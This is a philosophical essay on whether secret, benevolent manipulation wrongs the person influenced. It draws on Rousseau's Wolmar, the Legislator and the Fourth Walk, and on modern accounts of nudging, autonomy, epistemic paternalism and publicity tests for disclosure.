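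This is the hardest of Rousseau's cases to defend. The servants may well be better off than they would be in another house with a master who shouted at them, and they do receive the bonuses. But Wolmar profits from their hard work and contentment, and he would have a motive to arrange this even if it did them no good. The benefit to the servants therefore can't be the whole justification. At most, it shows that their interests happen to coincide with his.

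We would learn more from a case in which the servants' interests conflicted with Wolmar's. Suppose that a servant could earn more elsewhere, or that they could all get higher wages by asking together. A master who acted for their sake would want them to notice. Wolmar has taught them to compete with one another and to treasure his good opinion, and both habits would make it harder for them to leave or to ask. A defender could reply that employers have always tried to make work pleasant, and that nobody objects to a bonus. But the servants know about the bonus, and it is less clear that nobody would object to a hidden plan to shape what they want so that they never think of wanting anything else.

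Rousseau's standard for the Legislator would rule out what Wolmar does. Knee points out that the Legislator has no power except his wisdom, while Wolmar's power at Clarens is absolute. Rousseau kept lawmaking apart from command because he thought a man who had both would serve himself. Wolmar sets the customs of the house and gives the orders in it, and nobody votes. Emile was also supposed to outgrow his arrangement, whereas Wolmar's servants are to remain servants and, in his eyes, children.

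### The rules on lying in the Fourth Walk

As a young servant in Turin, Rousseau falsely accused another servant, Marion, of stealing a ribbon. In *Les Rêveries du promeneur solitaire*, written in his last years, he says that remorse for this lie had tormented him for fifty years. Yet he noticed that he had also made up many other stories without any regret. In the fourth of the book's "walks", he tries to work out why.

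He starts from a definition he remembers reading, that to lie is to hide a truth one ought to reveal. Everything then depends on which truths we owe to other people. If someone needs to know something for his happiness, Rousseau says, the truth belongs to him, and keeping it from him is the most unjust of thefts, because sharing it costs the other person nothing. But nobody is owed a truth that is of no use to anyone. It makes no difference to him whether he believes that the sand at the bottom of the sea is white or red. He then sorts false statements by whom they profit or harm:

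- a lie for one's own advantage is imposture;
- a lie for another person's advantage is fraud (the French is *fraude*);
- a lie told to do harm is calumny, the worst kind;
- a false statement that neither profits nor harms anyone is fiction, and isn't a lie at all.

Rousseau also rules out *mensonges officieux*, which an old English translation from Project Gutenberg Australia renders as "good-natured, or obliging falsehoods". They are real lies, he says, because deceiving people to someone's advantage is no less unjust than deceiving them to someone's disadvantage. He forbade himself both kinds so that he wouldn't have to weigh the benefit against the harm each time. Even a liar who means no harm must be certain that the false belief can't hurt anybody in any way, and Rousseau thinks such certainty is rare.

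This seems to condemn most of what the tutor did. Emile's conjuror and the stranger who followed the spoilt boy home were deceptions for the boys' advantage, so they count as fraud. A fable is innocent when the teller presents it as a fable, but nobody told Emile that he was watching one. The portrait of Sophie seems wrong by this standard too, although the tutor took care to say nothing untrue about her. In the same walk, Rousseau despises people with a reputation for honesty who won't tell a useful lie themselves, but skilfully help others to adopt it so that nobody can blame them. Their technique is the same as the tutor's, although they use it for their own interests and he uses it for Emile's.

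There is some room for a defence, though. Rousseau says that lies for someone's advantage are unjust because giving an advantage to a person who shouldn't have it disturbs the order of justice. This fits a case where my false praise gets a friend a post that somebody else deserved. It doesn't obviously fit a lie that benefits only the person who believes it. To condemn that lie, we need his other principle, that the truths people need for their happiness are their property. This principle would cover Saint-Preux, who surely had a claim to know what Wolmar thought was going on in his heart. It is much less clear that it would cover the name of the person who pulled up Emile's beans.

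One of Rousseau's examples fits the Legislator even more closely. Montesquieu had falsely presented his book *Le Temple de Gnide* as his translation of a Greek manuscript. Rousseau first calls this a positive lie. Educated readers saw through it, but simple and trusting ones were deceived and, in Rousseau's image, accepted from an ancient cup a poison they would have distrusted in a modern one. A few pages later, he says that the manuscript story is a very innocent fiction if the book is useful, and a lie that deserves punishment if the book is dangerous. The Legislator also attributes his own work to a false and more venerable author. Rousseau's first statement makes him a liar whatever the merits of his laws, while the second makes him innocent if the laws are good.

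The second statement would justify a great deal of undisclosed influence, but Rousseau himself objects to it. If the duty to tell the truth depends on whether the truth is useful, he asks, how can he be the judge of that? One person's advantage is often another's loss, and he can't be sure that he knows enough about the consequences to be fair. He never asks this question about the Legislator. He presents the rules in the Fourth Walk as those of his own conscience and doesn't discuss founding states or raising children, so it would be unfair to treat it as a retraction of the earlier books. But he gives no reason why a tutor or a lawgiver should find the question easier to answer.

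### A theory of hidden domination, or of influence with limits?

Readers of Rousseau have long disagreed about these passages, and Knee (2001), in *Images de Jean-Jacques*, describes the main camps. Lester Crocker, with twentieth-century totalitarianism in mind, specialised in exposing the most manipulative passages and regretted that they contradict the liberal content of Rousseau's thought. On this kind of reading, the citizens and the servants are dominated, meaning they are subject to a power they don't control, and the secrecy makes this worse because they can't object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* expresses some of the same suspicion, describing both the tutor and the Legislator as giving people the illusion of free choice without its substance. It also raises the question of who could have formed the Legislator, if people need good laws to become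 good.

Allan Bloom pointed out the same strategies and approved of them, placing Rousseau in the tradition of Plato's noble lies. Ruth Grant takes a third position in *Hypocrisy and Integrity*. According to Knee, she rejects both the blanket condemnation of duplicity and the hope that politics could work like an honest market in which everyone bargains openly over their interests. If that hope is false, politics will always involve some duplicity, and the useful task is to distinguish its tolerable forms from the others by their intentions or effects.

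The best support for a view like Grant's is that persuading without convincing doesn't have to involve deceit. Rousseau admired the ancients for moving people by gestures and examples. One of his examples was Brutus, who had his own sons put to death for conspiring against the Roman state. Brutus influenced the Romans without arguing or hiding anything, because they could all see what he had done and who had done it. Rousseau also says that the Legislator's great soul is the only miracle that can prove his mission. A Legislator who relied on his character alone, without invoking the gods, would still be persuading without convincing.

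Knee doubts that the limits go very far. He distinguishes consent obtained *by* duplicity from consent *to* duplicity. Emile gives the first kind as a boy and the second as a young man, after the tutor's account in Book IV. This distinction makes the tutor sound franker than he is, since that account mentions none of the tricks. In the 1987 article, Knee had called the tutor's new sincerity another mask, which seems more accurate. But Emile's case still differs from that of the citizens, because nobody ever tells them that a man wrote the words of the gods. Knee concludes that for Rousseau a people always remains a child, and that Rousseau doesn't regard less duplicity in politics as moral progress.

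This is hard to reconcile with Canon's citizens, who weigh reasons and correct their judgment by voting. But the two readings may concern different things. Citizens could judge a new tax well while believing a false story about where their constitution came from, just as Emile could find north while knowing nothing about the conjuror's instructions. Clarens, where none of the Legislator's limits apply, is the best evidence for Crocker's side. Grant's side is strongest in the chapter on the Legislator, where Rousseau evidently saw the danger and tried to guard against it.

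A reader can fairly draw several conditions from that chapter. Someone who secretly guides other people shouldn't also be able to command them, and shouldn't do it for his own profit. They must be free to refuse the particular thing he wants from them. Open argument must be unable to persuade them, and what he leads them to must be good for them on its merits. It would be a stretch to call these conditions Rousseau's general theory, because Wolmar breaks the first two every day and Saint-Preux, who describes the household, admires him for it.

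Rousseau never says that anyone must tell the adults afterwards. He doesn't say when the secret influence has to stop, even if a people has learned to deliberate and could now follow the reasons. Apart from the vote on the laws, he names nobody except the influencer to judge whether the influence is doing good, or whether an honest explanation would have failed. Wolmar, for example, decided both questions by himself and was wrong about his wife.

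## What is wrong with secret influence that leaves a person better off?

Wolmar's plan for his wife, Julie, failed, which makes it easy to criticise. If it had worked, everyone at Clarens would have been happier, and Julie and Saint-Preux would have become friends without ever learning that Wolmar had managed their feelings. Many readers would still think he had wronged them, but it is hard to say how.

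The simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms people. Applied to cases like this one, it leads to an awkward conclusion:

- Manipulating people is wrong only because it harms them.
- Some manipulation benefits the person manipulated and doesn't harm them.
- So that manipulation isn't wrong at all, and needs no excuse.

Manipulation can seemingly benefit a person, unless unwanted help can never do so. If manipulation were wrong only when it did harm, beneficial manipulation would not be wrong. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says most people reject that conclusion, so the premise about harm must be rejected too. People who object to nudges in cafeterias and pension plans don't usually withdraw the objection when they hear that the nudges do good. Noggle knows of few defences, if any, of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it does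 harm, though he accepts that harm makes it worse.

A defender of the premise could reply that secret influence makes people uncomfortable only because they are suspicious. Those who steer others in secret often serve themselves or misjudge what is good for someone else, so we have learned to distrust them all. David Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, answers that the discomfort remains even when we assume that nobody is abusing their power. It also remains when the influencer does know better, and when the person influenced agrees about what is good for him and merely lacks willpower, like a diner who admits he ought to have the salad instead of the fries. This isn't conclusive, because a habit of suspicion could persist in imaginary cases where there is nothing to suspect. But it is a good reason to look for something wrong with manipulation besides harm.

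### Autonomy

Philosophers most often object that manipulation infringes people's claim to autonomy because, unlike rational persuasion, it changes what they do without respecting their reasoning. It therefore wrongs them even if they gain from it.

But manipulation can also increase autonomy. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and teaches her to think critically about her own aims. Defenders of the autonomy argument can reply that the teacher reduced the student's autonomy for a while but increased it overall, so the manipulation was pro tanto wrong but justified. This reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks more autonomy later can't make up for interfering with it now.

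Sarah Buss (2005) rejects the argument altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she points out that a manipulator usually relies on the target to make a choice, and argues that a target who still chooses hasn't lost her autonomy. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would refuse to be manipulated. Courtship, for example, involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it, yet few people would want to live without courtship.

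One reply to Buss is that the manipulation autonomous people would welcome, such as manipulation in courtship, isn't wrongful. Another is that false beliefs reduce autonomy in a different way, by making it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen. The second reply applies well to swindlers, but it fails in the cases that matter most here. The beginner who believes that her pace has improved by 5 per cent wants to become a regular runner, and the false figure makes her more likely to succeed. If secret influence reduces her autonomy, it must do so in some way other than keeping her from her goals.

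Enoch offers an account of this kind, separating two values that people treat as one when they talk about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what one does, and non-alienation is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. A man who gives in to a dessert when he is committed to a diet has sovereignty without non-alienation. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, the man keeps to his commitment but doesn't have the final say.

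The best nudges seem to leave both values alone. Imagine that the man keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist. The owner of the cafeteria where he eats knows this and places the bacon away from eye level. He can still take it at no extra cost, and he is more likely to do what his own commitments require. Yet something does seem to be missing, and Enoch explains what it is by comparing him to an archer. A skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke has skill and has hit the target, but she didn't hit it *because* of her skill. Laid out as an argument, the account of nudging runs:

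- A choice is fully autonomous only if it fits the person's commitments because that person was in control of it.
- When a nudge works, the nudge is a large part of the reason why the choice fits.
- So even a nudge that leaves people free and serves their own commitments makes their choice less than fully autonomous.

If the man resists the bacon unaided, we can explain what he did by saying that it was his decision and he keeps kosher. If the owner nudged him, that explanation leaves out an important part of why he resisted.

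An obvious objection is that every choice has outside causes. A kind word from a colleague might have given the man the strength to resist. Enoch therefore uses "because" to refer to a good explanation, which mentions only what stands out in the context. If the owner puts the bacon on a low shelf for no particular reason, the placement has the same effect on the man, but we wouldn't usually mention the shelf in explaining his choice, and his autonomy suffers less or not at all. The loss of autonomy also comes in degrees. An employee has little to do with her pension saving if almost everyone sticks with the default, and more if many people opt out. And an employer who gives good reasons for saving, but gives them in a deep voice because he has heard that people trust deep voices, is partly persuading and partly nudging.

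Another objection is that, on this view, the owner should put the bacon at eye level so that the man can take full credit for resisting it. Enoch replies that autonomy is usually a by-product of pursuing other things, not something to aim at directly. Even if the owner has some reason to put the bacon there, other reasons could outweigh it. Still, the objection suggests that what a nudge takes away may sometimes be worth little to the person who loses it. A man who cares about keeping kosher might gladly give up some of the credit to avoid eating bacon.

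Enoch's conclusion leaves room for this, because he doesn't think that upsetting someone's autonomy is automatically even pro tanto wrong. He thinks it becomes wrong when the relationship between two people includes a duty not to do it. In one of his examples, you know that your partner gives way more easily after a good meal, so you only bring up holidays after dinner. You probably owe your partner more than that, though you don't have to keep a straight face while you make your case. Patricia Greenspan similarly suggested in 2003 that manipulation is immoral when it violates the terms of a particular relationship. This fits the running app, since a company that offers to measure someone's progress presumably owes her the measurement it took. It is harder to say what a government owes its citizens.

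On this account, a nudge reduces a person's autonomy even when it is disclosed, and secrecy reduces it further. If the cafeteria has a sign at the door saying that it nudges people towards salad, a customer's decision to go in helps explain why he ate salad, so he keeps more of his autonomy. He still has less than a customer who chose the salad on its merits.

### Using people for their own good

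Some philosophers think that manipulation is wrong because it treats people as things. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", and doesn't mind whether they are good reasons as long as they work. This idea comes from Kant, for whom respecting people means treating them as rational agents. But it risks ruling out too much, because if we could influence one another only by unemotional argument, we could never appeal to anyone's feelings.

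Massimo Renzo (2025), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, avoids this problem by locating the wrong in how a manipulator uses the target's reasoning. He starts from Kant's principle that we mustn't use people merely as means. A manipulator's plan depends on the target's reasoning, and he arranges things so that her own reasoning leads her where he wants her to go. The manipulator therefore uses the capacity that makes her a person as a means to his ends.

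Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes a nudge in which a technology firm hires a "Wellness Guru" to lay out its cafeteria. He puts well-lit bowls of fruit at the entrance and hides the cookies below the cutlery at the far end. Employees who want something tasty but don't want to inspect every dish may follow the sensible rule of taking the first thing that is good enough, which leads them to the fruit. Parmer argues that people can reason perfectly well under the influence of a nudge, and that a designer can exploit this to lead them towards his own ends instead of theirs.

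Renzo argues that even when a benevolent manipulator helps you reach your own goal, he imposes an end of his own, namely that you reach it. He cares about your happiness, but he doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue your goals. The company behind the running app might want exactly what the beginner wants, but it has still decided for her that she will keep running.

This answer seems too broad, because a friend who honestly urges the beginner to keep running also has the end that she should reach her goal. Renzo would need to say that the friend's end is conditional in a way that the company's isn't. The friend wants her to go on if she is persuaded, and leaves her free to reject the reasons. The company wants her to go on whatever she would have decided from the real figures. That difference is real, but it lies in how they influence her, since both have the same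 end in mind.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, draws a similar distinction for paternalism in general. He thinks paternalists substitute their own judgment for someone else's because they believe theirs is better, and so deny that person's standing as an equal. Honest argument doesn't do this, since it leaves the decision to the other person's judgment. Cholbi thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong but that a large enough benefit can justify it.

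The more deeply a paternalist interferes, the larger the benefit must be to justify it. A friend who wants you to be more frugal might insist that you not give her birthday presents, or disable the pop-up advertisements on your computer that feed your compulsive spending. Cholbi finds the second more objectionable, even if both save you the same amount. In his view, an intervention is worse the more it replaces your identity as a rational agent with the paternalist's, and the more mistrust it shows. He adds that we owe people some deference even when they reason badly. Otherwise the objection to paternalism would disappear whenever the paternalist had good evidence that someone was about to choose foolishly.

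### Mistakes and rights

Noggle's own theory, the Mistake Account of 2025, is supposed to cover both trickery and pressure. Someone who manipulates you gets you to make a mistake. If he tricks you, the mistake is the faulty belief or emotion you adopt. If he pressures you, it is akrasia, or acting against your better judgment, as people do when nagging wears them down. Mistakes are bad, so manipulation is bad even when the result is good. On this account, Irving did something bad when he frightened Tonya, but he did it to prevent a much worse mistake.

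Influence that corrects a mistake the person was already making is a harder case. Suppose a smoker halves any risk his doctor tells him about. The doctor knows this and doubles the figure, so the smoker ends up with the right estimate. He now has a true belief about smoking but a false one about what his doctor thinks, and Noggle can still object to the false belief.

Suppose a patient is terrified of a safe operation, and her doctor secretly uses soft music to bring her fear down to a reasonable level. The doctor hasn't induced a mistake, so the Mistake Account seems to imply that she hasn't manipulated the patient, even though she influenced her secretly and without argument. Some people will welcome this result. Anyone who thinks the patient has a complaint must base it on something other than a mistake, such as a right to know what her doctor is doing to her.

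Noggle mentions two further worries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that manipulation feels like a violation to many of its victims, while mistakes as such do not. The second, which he credits to Shlomo Cohen, is that mistakes may not be bad in the right way to explain why manipulation wrongs someone, since we all make mistakes every day without anybody wronging us. Noggle could say that the wrong lies in causing another person's mistake, but then he must explain why this wrongs her if she ends up better off.

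Perhaps secret influence wrongs the runner because she has a right against it. Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some right that people have anyway. On her view, manipulation isn't wrong in itself. The runner plausibly has a right that the company not lie to her about what it measured, but she has no obvious right that it print her best and worst weeks in the same size of type. Enlarging the best week therefore wouldn't wrong her, which is what most people would probably say.

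Gibert has more trouble with the case of Janice's father. Mike used Janice's guilt to influence her, but he told no lies, broke no promise, and was presumably entitled to say that he was worried. Gibert could say that Mike didn't wrong her, or that she had a right not to be manipulated through guilt. But the second answer looks like inventing a right to save the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against.

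Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, and Renzo's own theory conflicts with it. If Renzo is right, Mike wronged his daughter Janice by using her concern for her parents to serve his own ends, even if he respected all her other rights. Gibert might answer that people have a right not to be used in this way. They would then agree that Mike wronged Janice, and disagree only about whether we have any reason to believe in that right apart from our objection to manipulation.

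### Is manipulation usually harmless?

Cohen (2025) denies that there is a general wrong to explain, holding that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He considers influence manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a machine. It may involve getting inside people's heads, exploiting their weaknesses, hiding what one is doing, affecting them in ways they don't want, or departing from what they expect in the situation. No single feature is required and many come in degrees, so mild everyday influence also counts. For example, someone who notices that a guest feels insecure and calms him by non-rational means does him a favour by manipulating him.

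Cohen argues that people depend on influence of this kind to get over awkwardness and misunderstanding, that it is too important to human cooperation to be inherently bad, and that it seems bad only because we think of the worst examples. Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we can define manipulation this broadly if we like, but we will still want to know why the wrongful cases are wrong. Cohen's list of features also gives a reason to be more suspicious of secret influence than of a host's charm. Guests expect hosts to put them at ease, and most can tell when it is happening, whereas runners don't expect an app to inflate their results and can't tell that it does.

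Drerup (2017), in *What Exactly (if Anything) Is Wrong with Paternalism Towards Children?*, argues against dismissing all paternalistic manipulation, writing mainly about education. He thinks a benevolent motive often makes manipulation better, so manipulating a child paternalistically is not doubly wrong. For example, we judge someone who tricks a child to protect her less harshly than a mobile phone seller who tricks one for profit.

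Drerup also denies that it is always insulting to think you know better than someone else, since parents, friends and even governments sometimes do know better. A young child may not have settled interests of her own for an adult to override. Refusing to interfere can also be a fault if it comes from indifference. He follows the philosopher Jonathan Dancy in holding that a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another, so we have to judge each case separately.

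These arguments work against the view that paternalistic manipulation is always unjustified, but they are weaker against the pro tanto view. A kind motive may improve manipulation without removing what is wrong with it, just as a thief who gives the money to charity is better than one who keeps it but has still stolen it. The points about young children also don't apply to most adults, who have settled interests and can follow reasons. Judging case by case is harder when the influence is secret, because often only the influencer knows enough to judge.

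### Withholding evidence so that someone reaches the truth

Influence on belief needs separate treatment because it can work entirely through good reasons. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it on those grounds, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she tells Bob is true and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

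Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It is a form of epistemic paternalism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman described in 1991 as using one's own judgment to control what information people get, so that they will form better beliefs. Anna wouldn't be manipulating Bob if she had left out the facts because she was short of time, or because she wanted to avoid a distraction and didn't care who won. What Bob can expect also matters, and he has no warning that Anna might leave facts out. By contrast, judges keep some evidence about a defendant's past misconduct from juries but tell the jurors that such rules exist, and customers know that a car salesman won't volunteer the car's faults.

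Cholbi counts withholding information for someone's benefit as paternalism. The paternalist keeps quiet because of what the other person would conclude if she spoke, so she regulates his reasoning by an omission as she might have done by an act. On this view, Anna interferes with Bob's thinking even though he reasons just as he would have if the subject of fetal development had never come up.

Breakey gives three reasons for thinking that Anna wrongs Bob. First, Bob agreed to a discussion in which he expected to hear whatever he would consider relevant. He didn't agree to what Anna is doing, and it would stop working if she told him about it. Second, she treats his reasoning as an obstacle to get around, when she could have shown him the facts and argued about what they prove. Third, even if Anna reasons better than Bob, his judgment is meant to govern his own life, so the choices he makes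 based on this belief are less fully his own.

The best defence of Anna is that Bob will make better decisions if his beliefs are true, and other people may benefit too. Breakey accepts that this could justify rational manipulation in rare and urgent cases, but not in ordinary life, where we don't usually think that good results excuse violating someone's consent and autonomy. That argument alone wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks good results often do excuse it. But Breakey also argues that Bob gains less than Anna supposes. Bob has never heard the best evidence against his new belief, so he may drop the belief the first time someone mentions that evidence, and he may stop trusting Anna. She has also left uncorrected whatever error would have led him astray, and he has lost the chance to learn from it.

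Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that autonomy isn't at stake when a belief matters only as a means to something else. For example, scientists who test drugs care about public safety, and jurors care about reaching the right verdict. Breakey agrees that such people would probably accept limits on what they see. But he thinks whether autonomy is at stake depends on what the believer values, and people generally value making up their own minds.

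Enoch's archer helps to explain what Bob is missing. The example comes from a theory of knowledge on which knowing something means reaching the truth because one has thought well. Bob has thought well, and we can suppose that he has reached the truth. But a good explanation of why he holds the right view about abortion would have to mention Anna's silence. Since his conclusion is true, he can't complain that Anna left him with a false opinion on the main question. He still lacks the kind of achievement he wanted when he joined the discussion.

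We have also been assuming that Anna is right, but she only has a strong conviction on a disputed moral question. Breakey notes that people tend to overrate both their rationality and the accuracy of their beliefs. By keeping the awkward facts from Bob, Anna also protects her view from anything he might have said about them.

The stakes are higher when experts do this to the public. Stephen John (2018) argues that scientists shouldn't always be open about how science works. Laypeople have an idealised picture of it, he says, so they lose confidence in sound results when they learn about normal practices such as excluding some data sets. He points to the "climategate" controversy, which weakened some people's belief in global warming. Breakey replies that this would be rational manipulation on a very large scale. A lawyer may also keep facts from people, but the rules that require it are public.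 John admits that hiding how science works can strengthen the idealised picture, so the public would be even easier to shock the next time.

Teaching children is the clearest exception. Teachers leave out some true facts because their pupils would draw the wrong conclusion. Breakey doesn't think this is wrong, since children have a weaker claim to autonomy and good teaching strengthens their ability to judge. He borrows David Godden's condition that epistemic paternalism should make people better reasoners, until they can understand and endorse the interference. Emile's walk near Montmorency might meet this condition, since he came away with a method he could test for himself. Bob, however, comes away with Anna's conclusion and is no better at judging the facts she kept from him.

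## What must be disclosed, to whom and when?

Judges keep some evidence from jurors, as Anna kept some from Bob, but only the jurors knew that this might happen. If that knowledge excuses the judges, disclosure can justify hidden influence without revealing everything. A judge who told jurors exactly what had been left out would be giving them the evidence. This leaves open how much the influencer must reveal, to whom and when.

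The main proposals differ on who must be told and when. The table applies each one to the app that tells a beginner their pace has improved by 5 per cent when it has improved by 3 per cent.

| Version | Who learns of the influence, and when | What the fitness company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | The runner, in general terms, before it starts | Ask at sign-up whether it may sometimes overstate her progress |
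| Notice at the time | The runner, while it is happening | Label the 5 per cent as inflated |
| Later disclosure | The runner, afterwards | Show her the true figures once she has formed the habit |
| Disclosure to a third party | A regulator, committee or outside expert, at any time | Open its method to an independent reviewer |
| Readiness to disclose | Nobody, unless someone asks | Have a defence that it would be willing to give in public |

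Notices can also differ in how much they disclose. In a cafeteria with the healthy food at eye level, a notice could tell diners where the food is, that its position affects what people pick, and that somebody put it there for that reason. The philosophers De Marco and Douglas (2023) distinguish these three kinds of fact in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. A notice could state them about this particular counter or about cafeterias in general. Only the effect and the intention would be new to most diners.

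De Marco and Douglas also distinguish telling people about an influence from their being aware of it. Even without a sign, Cass Sunstein would recognise that the layout was meant to influence diners' choices. A manager's willingness to disclose and defend the layout if asked may restrain the manager, but it doesn't help other diners notice the influence.

### Could the influencer defend it in public?

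Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind for law and politics in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that any action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim fails this test if announcing it would defeat its purpose or provoke everyone's opposition. Kant thought a maxim could provoke everyone's opposition only if it threatened everyone with injustice.

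One of his examples is a state that promises to help an ally but thinks it may break its word if its own survival is at stake. If the ruler published this reservation, other states would refuse the alliance. Similarly, a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour lying between two parts of its territory can't say so, because the small states would unite against it or other powers would want the same territory.

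Kant warned that a maxim that passes the test isn't necessarily just, because someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide his plans. His own discussion of rebellion shows how the test can favor the powerful. Rebels have to plot in secret, so Kant concludes that they act wrongly even against a tyrant. The ruler, who expects to win, can announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt. Similarly, a company whose customers have nowhere else to go could announce that it inflates their results and keep doing it.

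Kant ended with a positive version of the principle, under which a maxim that *needs* publicity to achieve its purpose agrees with both justice and good politics. He put off developing the idea, but it fits some kinds of influence well. For example, members of a running club might run more because they post their weekly distances for one another to see, an arrangement that only works if they know about it.

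In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose for their society under fair conditions. They must choose assuming that everyone will know the principles and know that everyone else accepts them. A society whose stability depends on its citizens misunderstanding it can't meet this requirement. Rousseau's Legislator would have trouble meeting it, since his people obey the laws partly because they are wrong about who wrote them. But Rawls's requirement applies to a society's basic principles, and it doesn't settle whether an official must announce every redesigned form.

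Sissela Bok adapted the idea to individual lies in *Lying* (1978). Someone tempted to lie for a good reason should ask whether that reason would convince a public of reasonable people, including those who might be lied to. Bok didn't trust liars to judge this by their own consciences, because they overrate their motives and underrate the harm. Friends and colleagues are only slightly better judges, since they often share the liar's outlook. Claire agreed to help Wolmar with his plan for Julie, but by Bok's standard Wolmar needed to convince people who would look at it from Julie's side. In a passage Stokke quotes, Bok says that people who discover they were lied to about something important see that the lie kept them from choosing on the best information available.

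Thaler and Sunstein's version, in *Nudge* (2008), bars a government from selecting a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. The rule is mainly for governments, though they recommend it to companies too. They credit it to Rawls, but the wording is their own interpretation of him. Hansen and Jespersen report in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) that Thaler and Sunstein give two reasons for the rule. A government that breaks it faces embarrassment if the policy comes to light, and it fails to respect its citizens because it treats them as tools.

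The threat of embarrassment only restrains officials who expect somebody to find out. The argument from respect applies even to secrets that nobody will uncover, but it seems to require more than the principle does, since a government can satisfy the principle by having an excellent defence ready without telling anyone about the policy. De Marco and Douglas report that Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch therefore argue that governments should tell people when they exploit flaws in people's decision-making, even if this makes the influence less effective. Hausman and Welch would seem to accept a fairly general announcement.

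### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

Henry Sidgwick denied that an act has to be fit for publicity in order to be right. As a utilitarian, he believed that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's equally. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he drew an awkward conclusion from this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Whether an act is right depends on its consequences.
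- Openness changes the consequences, because other people may copy the act in the wrong circumstances or lose trust in whoever does it.
- So it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do in front of everyone, and right to recommend privately what it would be wrong to advocate openly.

On Sidgwick's view, a doctor may be right to save a despairing patient with a lie if nobody will find out. If everybody knew that doctors did this, patients would stop believing good news, and the practice would do more harm than good. Sidgwick applied the same reasoning to his own conclusion. He thought most people would misuse the idea that secrecy can make an act right, so utilitarians should keep that idea fairly quiet too. He admitted that this sounded paradoxical, but thought the puzzle would disappear in a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians.

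Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that knows the true theory and leaves everyone else to live by simpler rules. He objected that people who think this way don't care whether a society is transparent to its members. He was also dissatisfied with the version that puts the elite and the masses inside one person, who follows ordinary morality most of the time and thinks as a utilitarian in quiet moments. Someone who is honest and loyal in daily life will find it hard to stay that way if, on reflection, he sees honesty and loyalty only as useful devices.

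Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They accept that under consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results, it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do or advocate openly. They don't think this refutes consequentialism, and they think it helps explain how we can accept the theory and still disapprove of some acts it permits. For instance, the habit of condemning doctors who lie does a great deal of good, so a consequentialist would want us to keep it, even if we then condemn the rare lie that was right.

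This reply will satisfy consequentialists more than people who think the patient has her own claim to the truth. In practice, the doctor also has to estimate the benefit of the lie, the chance of discovery and the damage to trust without consulting anyone who might disagree. Bok wanted lies justified to an audience because liars are bad at such estimates. Secrecy is also harder to maintain when more people are involved. One doctor may be able to keep one secret, but a company that inflates every beginner's figures needs engineers who know about it, and any user with a stopwatch could expose it, so Sidgwick himself would have had reason to condemn the app.

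### Public policies with hidden instances

A policy can be public while its individual uses stay hidden. Police forces can tell drivers that they use unmarked cars without telling them which cars. Drivers can then argue about the practice and vote against politicians who support it.

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) distinguishes two kinds of transparency about nudges. A government offers type transparency when it announces that it uses a technique, and token transparency when it reveals each use. Bovens thinks type transparency isn't enough. A government that admitted to using subliminal messages would still be influencing its citizens in a way they couldn't detect.

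Disclosing every use of a nudge, however, would be absurd, as Ivanković and Engelen explain. Nobody expects a reminder of each law whenever it becomes relevant. Labels might also make nudges less effective. Bovens holds that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges typically "work better in the dark", a claim that researchers have since tested.

One of Bovens's examples shows what people can do with the information once they have it. Buyers of a new car often add an expensive radio, though they would never pay that much for the same radio the next day. When someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent. They may decide to do without the radio, or remind themselves the next day that they would have been happy to buy it with the car. In both cases they stop being driven by something they don't regard as a reason.

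Bovens argues that the government needn't point out each nudge, but a watchful person must be able to spot it, work out its purpose and blow the whistle if the government has gone too far. Schmidt adds that this mustn't take unreasonable effort.

Thaler and Sunstein also reject subliminal advertising, even if the advertiser discloses it beforehand, because it is invisible and so nobody can monitor it. Hansen and Jespersen argue that this relies on a much stronger principle than the one about public defence. If being invisible is enough to make an influence unacceptable, then so are the stripes on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, one of Thaler and Sunstein's favourite examples, which make drivers feel they are speeding up before a dangerous curve. Planners who know about such effects must then either break the rule or neglect drivers' safety.

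Hansen and Jespersen propose matching the safeguard to the nudge. They ask whether people can work out its aim and method for themselves, and whether it affects their deliberate choices or only their automatic behaviour. Their advice then varies:

- A driving-licence form may openly require applicants to say whether they want to be organ donors. This makes people think and hides nothing, so the authorities only have to answer for the small nuisance.
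- A fake speed bump slows drivers before they can think, but they recognise it afterwards. The authorities should be ready to defend it and give people an easy way to complain.
- A rearranged cafeteria changes habits without anyone noticing. The employer should actively tell the staff what it has done and why, and perhaps get their general consent.
- A doctor may frame the risks of a treatment so that the patient deliberates her way to the doctor's preferred option. This requires the patient's explicit consent to that particular use.

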